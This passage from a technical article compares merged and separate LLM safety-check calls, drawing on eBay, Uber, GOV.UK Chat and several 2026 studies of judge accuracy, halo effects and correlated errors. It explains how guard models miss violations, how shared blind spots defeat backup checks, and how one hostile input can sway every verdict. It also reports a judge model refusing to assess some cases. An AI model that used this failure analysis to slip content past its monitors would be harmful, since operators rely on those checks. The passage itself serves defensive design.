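3. It scores each draft on personal data, unacceptable content, format and rules specific to payment disputes.
4. It combines those scores into one compliance score and stops if the best draft reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it generates more drafts until time runs out.

Each check keeps its own score, and a developer can switch the personal-data and content checks on or off separately. Sundar and Morabia note that existing guard models could serve as individual checks within the service. The new design probably makes more model calls than the old one, because it writes several drafts for each request.

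What the service does merge is the verdicts. If check *j* gives a draft *y* a score gⱼ(y) between 0 and 1, and has a weight wⱼ, the compliance score is the weighted average

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A draft can contain a serious violation and still have a passing average. Suppose the personal-data check has a weight of 1, the other checks have a combined weight of 9, and the threshold is 90%. A draft that exposes a customer's address but passes everything else scores exactly 90%, so it counts as compliant. In the old design, the personal-data check alone could have stopped it. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any draft that fails one of the most important checks, whatever its average. eBay may have chosen weights with a similar effect, but Sundar and Morabia publish neither the weights nor the threshold. Masking personal data in the evidence also reduces the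 danger.

It is also unclear what happens to a draft that never reaches the threshold. The published pseudocode returns the best draft when time runs out, whatever its score, but a diagram of the same system shows drafts below the threshold going to a person.

### What eBay measured

According to Sundar and Morabia, a typical run makes five attempts, finishes within a 20-second limit and reaches 91% compliance. Under their formula, the 91% is a weighted score, not the share of documents that obey every rule. It could mean that a draft almost satisfied all the checks or that it failed one completely.

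They also compared how often eBay won disputes with the new system and in a control group:

| Type of dispute | New system | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) |
| Item not received | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) |
| All disputes | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) |

Much of the overall difference of 11 percentage points comes from the mix of cases. Fraud disputes were easier to win in both groups, and they made up 76% of the new system's cases but only 46% of the control group's. With the same mix, the control group would have won about 43% of its disputes, and the difference would have shrunk to about 3 points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

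Sundar and Morabia warn that they did not assign disputes to the groups at random and that the mix of cases may have affected the result. They therefore describe an association and don't claim that the guardrails caused the improvement. When they separate the results by type of dispute, the difference is barely statistically significant for missing items and not significant for fraud.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether merging the checks helped, because it compares disputes that used the new system's AI-written summaries with disputes that did not. Better writing could raise the win rate even if the checks had no effect. To test the merger, eBay would have to run the same drafts through both the old, separate checks and the new service, then count the violations each let through. Sundar and Morabia report no such comparison. They also omit the cost per summary,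 the distribution of delays, the share of drafts that went to a person, and results for versions of the system without multiple drafts or with different weights.

They do offer a formula for when the new design should save money:

$$\text{expected cost} = c \times \text{model calls} + m \times \text{cases a person handles}$$

Here c is the cost of a model call and m is the cost of having a person handle a case. Suppose a call costs 1 cent and a person's time costs $2 per case. Making five calls instead of one adds 4 cents per case, which is worthwhile if it spares staff at least one case in fifty. eBay's design therefore uses more model calls in the hope of saving staff time, whereas GOV.UK Chat aimed to save on model calls.

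### Two more accounts from engineers

*Persona Guardrail* describes Uber's guardrail, which is closer to GOV.UK Chat's. It makes one call to check the request and another to check the answer, and each call applies all the rules for that stage. The model replies with a single token, so developers can't tell from the reply which rule a message broke. They can with GOV.UK Chat's list of numbers, which takes a few more tokens.

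Uber also tested what happens when a call has to apply more rules. It began with an allowlist, a description of what the agent is supposed to do, and added a blocklist of things to refuse. On 2,000 test messages, the three versions made these errors:

| Rules in the call | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 2.0% | 8.2% |

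Adding the blocklist more than halved the misses but more than doubled the false alarms. The extra false alarms seem to come from the blocklist itself, not from merging it with the allowlist. If Uber had run the two lists as separate calls and let either of them block a message, the false-alarm rate would have been at least 8.7%, because every false alarm from the blocklist would still have counted. The merged call's rate was slightly lower than that.

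The test doesn't show whether separate calls or the merged call would miss fewer violations. The merged call missed 2.0%. Separate calls would have missed at most 4.7%, but their rate could be above or below 2.0%, depending on how often both lists missed the same messages.

Uber concluded that the allowlist worked best alone, but it still keeps a central blocklist of common attacks for all its agents, so that it only has to add a new attack once. Sundar and Morabia describe the same wish for consistency at eBay.

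Uber's engineers also found that when an entry on the allowlist overlaps with one on the blocklist, the model receives conflicting instructions and its verdict becomes less certain. They therefore look for overlaps and decide in advance which rule should apply. The GOV.UK team had postponed studying a similar question, the order and importance of its rules.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) takes merging further, with a small model that labels text but doesn't generate it, and checks for unsafe content and personal data in a single pass. The developers say that using one model instead of several makes the system simpler, cheaper to run and easier to deploy. On one A100, a chip for running AI models, the compact version handled 193.6 requests per second, and 99% of them finished within 900 milliseconds. It was much faster than GLiNER2 Multi, an existing model, under the same conditions, but the comparison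 doesn't show how much of its speed comes from merging the two checks.

### What outsiders can verify

Of these four accounts, only the GOV.UK record compares merged and separate calls for the same set of checks, and it is the only one without figures. Outsiders can't easily measure the difference themselves. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team published most of the chatbot's code but kept the prompts private, because its tests had shown that access to them would give attackers a significant advantage and because some contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write. eBay hasn't released its dispute records or production code. Uber also withholds its production prompt, but it has published its test messages and lists of rules, so other researchers could run its lists as separate calls and compare the results.

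None of the four teams describes merging its checks and later separating them. This is only weak evidence that merging works well, because a company has little reason to publicise a safety design that failed, and a team that never measured its separate checks might not notice that the merged check misses more.

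## How accuracy changes when one call judges several things

The GOV.UK team published no figures on how merging affected accuracy, but several research groups have measured it. In most of their experiments, a model judged the same texts twice, once with all the criteria in one call and once with a separate call for each criterion. The merged call usually did worse, by anywhere from less than one point to more than fifty, depending on the model and the rules. However, one strong model did better with a merged call on simple rules. Only one of the experiments tested safety policies, while most tested judgements of quality, such as whether an answer follows its instructions.

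### Why a merged judge can reach a different verdict

Suppose a judge applies rules r₁ to rₙ to a draft x and writes verdicts v₁ to vₙ. A language model chooses each token on the basis of all the text before it, so the probability of its verdict on rule k is

$$\text{separate: } p(v_k \mid x, r_k) \qquad\qquad \text{merged: } p(v_k \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n, v_1, \dots, v_{k-1})$$

In the heater shop's merged call, the wording of the personal-data rule and what the judge has just written about personal data can both affect the verdict on harmful advice, even though neither is relevant to whether taping down a tilt switch is dangerous.

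A judge that checks for several things in one call may search the draft carefully for leaked addresses but only skim it for dangerous tips. It may also show a halo effect, where its impression of one quality affects its verdicts on others. For example, a draft might pass the harmful-advice rule partly because it is polite and well organised.

The order of the rules may also matter, though the GOV.UK team had not yet studied this. Earlier verdicts can influence later ones. If the judge has already written "pass" four times, that pattern in the text can make a fifth "pass" more likely, whatever the draft contains.

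Separate calls eliminate the influence of rule order and earlier verdicts. They may not remove the halo effect, because a judge asked only about harmful advice still reads the polite tone.

### Checklists for written answers

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether an answer follows its instructions. Each instruction came with a checklist averaging about five items, such as whether a list runs from the oldest book to the newest. The judge received either one item per call or the whole checklist in one call. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on violated ones, so guessing would score 50%.

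| Judge | One item per call | Whole checklist in one call | Loss from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 82.2% | 70.4% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 75.5% | 63.4% | 12.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 77.4% | 69.9% | 7.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 69.0% | 61.0% | 8.0 points |

Reasoning before the verdict added 7 to 9 points with both separate and merged calls, but GPT-4.1 still did better with separate calls and no reasoning than with a merged call and reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B did about equally well with those two options.

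The losses in the table are probably much larger than a developer would see in practice, because of how Pan and colleagues chose the items. They had four models judge whole checklists and threw out every item on which all four agreed, which left only items that cause trouble for merged judges. The same models then judged the remaining items one at a time. If they now agreed, the item went into an "Easy" set, with their shared verdict as the correct answer. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on Easy items with separate calls and 79.7% with merged calls, but the first score was close to guaranteed because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models.

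The "Hard" set is a fairer test. It contains items on which the four models still disagreed, and two other models supplied the answers. On this set, merging lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 4.2 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 5.2 points when both reasoned first. On Hard items about system instructions (standing orders that a developer gives a chatbot), the two models scored 4 and 6 points higher with the merged call.

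The benchmark kept 3,486 of about 20,700 checklist items, or 17%. If merging made no difference on the other 83%, a 12-point loss on the benchmark would be a loss of about 2 points on the full collection.

Merged verdicts also depended more on the choice of judge. Three models scored the same set of answers from one small model. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% with merged calls and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasoning. Because the two setups differ in both respects, some of the narrowing may come from the reasoning.

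### Which errors become more common

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a merged judge misses more violations or raises more false alarms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They tested two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion. Each judged answers from two models to questions in medicine and science, for a total of eight settings. The researchers treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict.

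Merging lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. The small judge became more permissive. It recognised more of the criteria that an answer met, but it also accepted more answers that failed a criterion. The larger judge changed much less.

With the small judge, merging raised the share of "true" verdicts for criteria at every position in the list, but most at the beginning and in the middle. A developer who puts the most important rule first, hoping the judge will give it the most weight, could therefore get the opposite result with a small model.

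How this carries over to safety checks depends on the wording of the prompt. In these tests, "true" meant that the answer met the criterion, but in GOV.UK Chat's prompt, "True" means that the answer breaks a rule. Such a prompt will produce more misses if merging makes the judge lenient, but more false alarms if merging just makes it write "true" more often. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so a developer has to measure both error rates.

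Merging also made verdicts less repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the same verdict five times, the answers agreed less often in seven of the eight settings. The small judge's explanations also supported its verdicts less often, which is a problem for anyone who reads the explanations to find out why a check blocked something.

### What the savings cost in two other tasks

The smallest measured loss of accuracy comes from *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model by having it write eight answers to each question and rewarding the ones that a judge preferred. The judge compared every pair of answers on three to five criteria. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so using a separate call for each criterion took 112 calls per question, while merged calls took 28.

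The model trained with separate calls averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, and the one trained with merged calls averaged 62.23. Merging cut the judge's token use by 74%, from 2.00 billion to 0.52 billion. The heater shop could not expect to save as much, because each criterion in this experiment was only a short phrase. When the researchers repeated the training with an older model, the averages were 49.84 with separate calls and 48.39 with merged calls. Merging lowered the score on every benchmark for both models, so the loss is probably real, though small.

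This result is little evidence of how accurate single verdicts are, because Shen and colleagues measured the trained model, not the judge's accuracy. Training draws on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so many of the judge's mistakes can cancel out. A safety check has no such averaging, so if the shop's judge wrongly passes the tip about the tape, a customer reads it even if the judge is right about the next thousand drafts.

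In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) looked for barriers that make websites hard to use for people with disabilities, such as images without a text description. They tested 250 pairs of a web page and an accessibility criterion. Expert audits had reported violations for 78 pairs, and the researchers treated the other 172 as free of violations. Their merged judge made three calls per page, each covering a group of criteria, while their separate judge made one call per pair.

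| Arrangement | Cost | Violations found (of 78) | False alarms (of 172) | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, without hints | $6.38 | 52 | 33 | 0 |
| Merged, with hints | $7.29 | 58 | 33 | 0 |
| Separate, with hints | $14.98 | 46 | 28 | 92 |

Simple code produced the hints, which were counts of suspicious elements on the page. Merging made almost no difference to detection. In the table, separate calls cost twice as much and found fewer violations, but they found fewer because only the separate judge could decline to decide. It declined in 92 cases, including 27 real violations. In the 158 cases it did decide, it found 46 of 51 violations, and the merged judge with the same kind of hints found 45 of those 51.

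A safety check that can decline to decide needs a rule for the undecided cases. If the software treated them all as violations, the separate judge would catch 73 of the 78 violations but raise false alarms on 93 harmless cases, more than half of the total. If the software let them all through, the check would miss 32 violations. A developer could also send the undecided cases to a person or a stronger model. A merged call could include the same option to decline.

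### The halo effect in essay marking

Teachers and examiners have long known that a marker who likes an essay's argument may also be generous about its grammar. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether language models do the same, and pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five skills, such as command of formal language, giving all five marks in one call.

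A good essay deserves high marks for several skills, so its marks can be similar without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the skill's difficulty. The halo measure is the average correlation between the five marks after subtracting those estimates. At 0 the remainders are unrelated, and at 1 they always move together. The twelve judges averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

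Sunkavalli then had the six cheapest judges mark each skill in a separate call. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce the halo effect, but the test was exploratory and added after the pre-registered part. It also didn't measure whether the marks became more accurate. Some of the drop may come from chance, since each of the five separate calls adds its own random variation, which makes the errors look less alike.

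Are people any better? The pre-registered comparison suggested that they are. Trained human markers had an average halo of 0.15, and the models exceeded this by just over 0.10, the margin set in advance. But the people had marked English essays on different skills. When Sunkavalli had the models mark two sets of those English essays on the same skills, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Models, median | Models, range | Two human markers |
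|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human markers' values also changed, although their marks were the same. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the human marks alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the joint analysis with the models. The measure evidently depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison came only after the first result was known. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a human reviewer who fills in one form for all the rules would show less of a halo effect than a merged judge.

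Repeating a merged call doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, averaging several scores from one judge made the result more stable but hardly more accurate, because the judge made similar mistakes each time.

### A direct test on safety policies

Merging could affect safety checks differently from essay grading and checklists. Checklist items usually concern one task, while a personal-data rule and a harmful-advice rule have little in common. Violations are also common in these tests but rare in a shop's ordinary traffic. And an attacker might try to hide a violation from the judge, which students writing exam essays don't do.

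Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested safety policies directly. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, in areas such as fraud, privacy and specialist advice. For each conversation they created three policies of increasing difficulty:

- The simplest policy has about 16 rules, each of which the judge can apply without considering the others.
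- The next has about 29 rules, including exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that make them stricter.
- The hardest has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in invented terms that no model could know from its training.

The merged judge read the whole policy and listed the rules the chatbot had broken. The separate judge received one rule per call. The score is the share of conversations in which the judge's list matched the correct one, averaged over four standards of strictness. The strictest requires a perfect match, while the loosest allows one missed rule and one wrongly listed rule if the chatbot broke six.

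| Judge | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, merged | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5, separate | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, merged | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, separate | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, merged | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, separate | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 |

When the policy contained exceptions, the merged scores of OpenAI's two Safeguard models fell sharply, to about 50 points below their scores with separate calls. Zhang and colleagues had organised the policy in advance so that each separate call included the context relevant to its rule, whereas the merged judge had to match each exception to its rule. The difference therefore reflects both the splitting and this preparation. A developer who splits such a policy has to do the same preparation, because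 a rule without its exception will produce false alarms.

The independent rules give the cleanest comparison and are the most like the heater shop's. On these rules, merging lowered the larger guard model's score by 8.5 points and the smaller one's by 2.6, but raised GPT-5.5's by 6.2. The researchers don't explain the gain. Perhaps seeing all the rules together helps a strong model tell which of several similar rules the chatbot broke.

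These scores are lower than they would be with only three rules, because a judge has to be right about some 16 rules at once. The larger guard model listed exactly the right rules in 38.6% of conversations with a merged call and in 46.5% with separate calls. If its errors on different rules were independent, its accuracy per rule would be 94.3% when merged and 95.4% when separate. At the same accuracy per rule, it would get all of three rules right 83.7% of the time when merged and 86.7% when separate, which would shrink the gap from 8 points to 3.

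The test also measures something slightly different from whether a judge blocks bad answers. The chatbot broke five to seven rules in an average conversation, so a judge could miss several and still stop the answer. If a shop sends the same stock reply for every violation, it doesn't matter whether the judge names the right rule. But a judge that misses the only rule an answer breaks would let that answer through, and the benchmark contains too many violations per conversation to show how often that would happen.

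GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases in merged calls, compared with 2.1% in separate calls. The scores exclude these refusals. The material was unpleasant enough to trigger the judge's safety training. Software that relies on such a judge needs a default result for refusals, as it does for cases where a judge abstains.

Of the five guard models the researchers tested, only the two Safeguard models could return a list of broken rules. The other three could judge only one rule at a time, so they can't be used for this kind of merged call.

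### When the answering model checks itself

The most extreme merger has the answering model do the safety check itself. Anthropic advised against this in December 2024. Its advice came from work with dozens of teams, not from published measurements, so it does not show how many violations a separate instance would catch that the answering model would miss.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) repeats the advice, again without data, and describes writing and evaluating as different tasks that are better separated. It also advises developers to try a single call first and split the work only if that call isn't reliable enough. For safety checks, this second piece of advice works only if the developer tests for misses, because a chatbot that lets a dangerous tip through once in a thousand answers will probably look reliable in fifty trials.

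A separate checking call can use the same model that wrote the answer, as GOV.UK Chat has done. The checking call has only one job, and its prompt needs no instructions about being helpful to the user.

In a single call, the position of the verdict limits what the check can do. If the model writes its verdict before the answer, it can judge only the question, so it can't catch the tip about the tape. If it writes the verdict afterward, it can read the tip but must contradict its own answer to flag it. A model that reasons at length before answering can partly avoid this problem by drafting, checking and revising in its reasoning. Even then, the same call has to pursue two aims that sometimes conflict.

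Some evidence suggests that a model's own text can sway its next verdict. Zhang and colleagues had judges assess medical and science answers, writing a short critique either before or after the verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then be swayed by it. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning first helped. Their judges were much larger than the smallest one Zhang and colleagues tested, so their reasoning may have been correct more often. Neither experiment had a model judge an answer it had just written, so they support the advice only indirectly.

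A developer can measure the difference without much work. The answering model adds a verdict to each draft it writes, then judges the same drafts in new calls that contain only the question, the draft and the safety rules. People label a sample of the drafts, including some that both checks passed. Because the same model does both checks, a difference in their miss rates shows what the separate call adds.

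### Do stronger models lose less?

Merging may mostly harm weak judges, and the problem may disappear as models improve. Several results support this. GPT-5.5 did better with merged calls on independent safety rules. As the merged judge in the web audit, it found 45 violations, while the separate calls found 46. In the medical and science tests, merging affected the larger judge much less than the small one.

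But a larger model doesn't always lose less accuracy from merging. On independent safety rules, the 120-billion-parameter guard model lost more than three times as many points as the 20-billion-parameter one. On the writing checklists, GPT-4.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B but lost more overall. That difference may come from how Pan and colleagues selected the items, since GPT-4.1 lost slightly less than Qwen2.5-32B on the Hard set.

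Averages can also hide large effects. Across all three kinds of safety policy, GPT-5.5 averaged 54.2 with merged calls and 55.5 with separate ones, but that small difference combines a gain of 6 points on independent rules with a loss of 13 on rules with exceptions. The reply therefore holds for GPT-5.5 when the rules are simple and separate, as a rule about personal data and a rule about harmful advice usually are, but it is much weaker for a refund policy full of exceptions.

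Good results on simple rules don't guarantee good results on complicated ones, even among the strongest models. Grok-4.3 matched GPT-5.5 on independent rules with merged calls, scoring 70.6. On rules with exceptions, it scored only 39.4, 17 points below GPT-5.5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran these large models at their highest reasoning setting, which is slow and expensive. A developer who merges checks to save time would probably choose a lower one. For GPT-5.5, the choice of setting made little difference on independent rules, but the highest setting scored 5.5 points above the low one on rules with exceptions and 14.5 points above it on rules in invented terms. Letting the model work as an agent, with tools and several steps, also helped, raising Claude Opus 4.7's score from 55.2 to 60.4 on a sample of the cases. Both methods recover some of the accuracy lost to merging but use up some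 of the time and money that merging saved.

For simple rules, using a better model improves accuracy more than giving each rule its own call. A conversation and its 16 independent rules come to about 1,600 tokens. At the prices used earlier for the heater shop, input for the small guard model would cost about $0.12 per thousand conversations with one merged call and up to $1.93 with 16 separate calls, which scored 2.6 points higher. Input for a merged call to a large model at $3 per million tokens would cost $4.80 per thousand conversations, and GPT-5.5 scored 15 points higher than the small guard model when both used merged calls.

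The ranking changes when the policy contains exceptions. The 120-billion-parameter guard model scored 64.7 with one prepared rule per call, while GPT-5.5 scored 56.8 with the whole policy in one call. A team with a complicated policy may therefore gain more from working out which exceptions belong to which rules than from paying for the strongest judge.

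## How much protection is lost when checks share their failures

Apart from any change in accuracy, merging two checks for the same danger removes a backup. The more often the separate checks were already missing the same violations, the less protection a developer loses by losing that backup.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the heater shop's jailbreak check and harmful-advice check each miss 10% of the attempts to use a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions. If their errors are independent, the harmful-advice check misses 10% of the attempts that get past the jailbreak check, so 1% of all the attempts get past both.

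Real checks may miss the same attempts more often than that. To find out, a developer can run both on a set of known violations, write 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two columns. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the covariance of the columns is the share of violations that both checks miss, minus p₁p₂. The correlation is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the share that gets past both:

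$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If two checks each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, so both checks miss 5.5% of cases. The harmful-advice check then catches only 45% of what the jailbreak check misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent.

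If one check misses 10% of violations and another misses 5%, the two together let 0.5% through when their errors are independent. But if the better check misses only violations that the other also misses, 5% get through, ten times as many. Each check's own test score would be the same in both cases, so testing the checks separately can't distinguish them.

Errors can correlate even if the checks have nothing in common, because some violations are harder to spot than others. A tip to tape down a heater's safety switch is easy to recognise as dangerous, while a tip to run the heater from an extension lead sounds like ordinary advice. Suppose four in five violations are so obvious that neither check misses them, and each check independently misses half of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of all violations, and both miss the same 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

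With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail at once, according to a proof cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Suppose three checks each miss 10% of violations and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The share of violations that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how their misses overlap. A developer with several backup checks therefore has to count the violations that get past all of them.

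### The price in false alarms

If any check can block a message, a violation has to get past all of them, but a harmless message also has to satisfy all of them. For n independent checks that each flag a share *a* of harmless messages, the share blocked is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

Ten checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% would block 9.6% of harmless messages. Correlation helps here, because checks that flag the same harmless messages block fewer of them in total. The shop from the earlier example receives 508 jailbreak attempts and 26,000 harmless questions. If each check misses 10% of attempts and flags 1% of harmless questions, the totals are:

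| Checks | Attempts let through | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 51 | 260 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 5 | 517 |
| Two checks, correlation of 0.5 | 28 | 389 |
| Two checks, identical errors | 51 | 260 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding the second check stops 23 more attempts but blocks 129 more harmless questions, bringing that total to 389. The shop might do just as well by keeping one check and lowering its threshold until it also blocks 389 harmless questions. A fair test of a backup check compares it with this cheaper alternative.

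The table uses the same correlation for both kinds of error, but in real checks the two correlations may differ. Two checks could miss the same attempts but raise false alarms about different questions. The second check would then give the shop little extra protection while adding nearly all of its own false alarms.

### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out almost all of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's emergency generators at once. Extra generators protect against a mechanical fault in one of them, but not against a flood that reaches them all.

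The simplest model of this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that defeat all the safeguards, and that the rest are independent. For n checks with a miss rate of p, the share of violations that gets past all of them is approximately

$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

If each check has a miss rate of 10% and half of those misses have a common cause (β = 0.5), two checks together miss 5.25% and three miss 5.01%. Adding more checks cannot bring this below 5%. If the errors were fully independent, a third check would cut the combined miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. When half the misses are shared, removing their common cause lowers the combined miss rate far more than adding another check.

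Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program, then running the versions side by side and having them vote on the answer. They expected teams that worked independently to make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs.

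Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, with the same average rate, this would have happened on at most about 170 inputs. The students had worked separately, but their errors were still not independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

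Language models have more in common than those students did. Companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and separate calls to one model use the same trained network.

### What one call shares

A merged call adds several common causes that separate calls avoid:

| Possible cause of failure | Merged call | Separate calls to one model | Calls to models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
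| Blind spots from training | Shared | Shared | Partly shared |
| Badly worded prompt | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Context | Everything shared, including other rules and earlier verdicts | Only the text under review shared | Only the text under review shared |
| Unreadable output | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Outage | Shared | Usually shared | Usually separate |
| Version update | Shared | Shared | Separate |

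Some of these causes affect accuracy even when every verdict concerns a different danger, as the experiments on checklists and safety policies showed. Others can remove all the verdicts at once. For example, if GOV.UK Chat's judge returns a garbled line or refuses to process the text, the software has no verdict on any rule. With separate calls, the shop could lose its verdict on harmful advice and still know whether the draft contains personal data.

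A shared outage is less dangerous if the answering model also goes down, because there is no answer to check. The risk arises if the answering model keeps working and the software delivers its answers without verdicts. If the software withholds every answer that lacks a verdict, merging can make the service more dependable. With three independent calls that each fail 1% of the time, the software would withhold about 3% of answers, compared with 1% for a merged call that fails at the same rate.

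If a provider replaces the model behind a name with a more lenient version, every check that uses that name may become more lenient at the same time, whether the calls are merged or separate. A developer can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and by testing the checks again before switching to a new one.

One hostile input can also affect every verdict that comes from a shared model.

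### Different judges with the same mistakes

Using a different model for each check would remove several of these causes, but it would provide little backup if the models make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with judges that differ in price and design. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive general language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models are classifiers that answer questions about a text with probabilities and write no explanation.

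All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, for which human judgements already existed. The pairs came from nine panels, or sets of graded material, that the researchers drew from seven public benchmarks. The material included chemistry answers, learners' essays, conversations and a chatbot's replies to health questions. The language models judged everything twice, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole list of criteria in a single call. Jev judged all nine panels for about 6 cents, and the language models cost approximately:

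| Judge | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | $11.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $3.40 |

Merging cut costs by about 45% for Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek's saving looks smaller partly because the service that handled the requests added a larger markup over list price for the merged run. At list prices, separate calls to DeepSeek would have cost about 1.6 times as much as merged ones.

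The cheap decision models were often about as accurate as the language models. With separate calls, Jev was significantly better in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. With merged calls, it was better in 4 and worse in 3. The Decider was better in 8 comparisons in each mode, and worse in 5 with separate calls and 6 with merged calls.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels that used graded scales, 84 in total. Three language models had judged each of those items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

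Judges would repeat some of each other's errors by chance, especially if they all tend to mark strictly. The researchers therefore calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts that people had given the same mark on the same criterion. For example, if Jev gave an essay's grammar a 2 where people gave it a 3, they counted how often Luna gave a 2 to other essays whose grammar people had marked 3. By this calculation, 50.3% of errors would have been repeated if the judges' errors were independent.

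| Language models' setup | Repeated Jev's errors | Expected | Repeated the Decider's errors | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 96.0% | 50.3% | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| All criteria in one call | 96.8% | 50.7% | 88.1% | 48.9% |
| More expensive models, one criterion per call | 94.8% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

Splitting the criteria into separate calls made almost no difference to how often the language models repeated these errors. Switching to the more expensive models also made almost no difference, at least for Jev's errors. A typical jury of several judges did not do significantly better than the most accurate single judge in any setup.

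The 96.0% figure overstates how much the judges' errors overlap in general, because it covers only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 points on six panels and by 9 points on the seventh. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable opinions, because on the panels with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

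These judgements were also mostly about quality rather than safety. The panel with health replies is the closest to the shop's harmful-advice check. There, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, well above the 24.8% expected by chance, but this would leave more room for one check to catch another's mistakes.

However, when checks only pass or flag a text, counting how often they give the exact same answer can understate the problem, because two checks can let the same violation through with different scores or reasons. On the essay panel, the language models repeated the Decider's wrong marks no more often than expected, but all 36 of their verdicts on its most confident errors were wrong, and many were further from the correct mark than the Decider's.

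### How widespread the overlap is

Larger surveys had already found that many models make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors with each other even when their companies and architectures were different.

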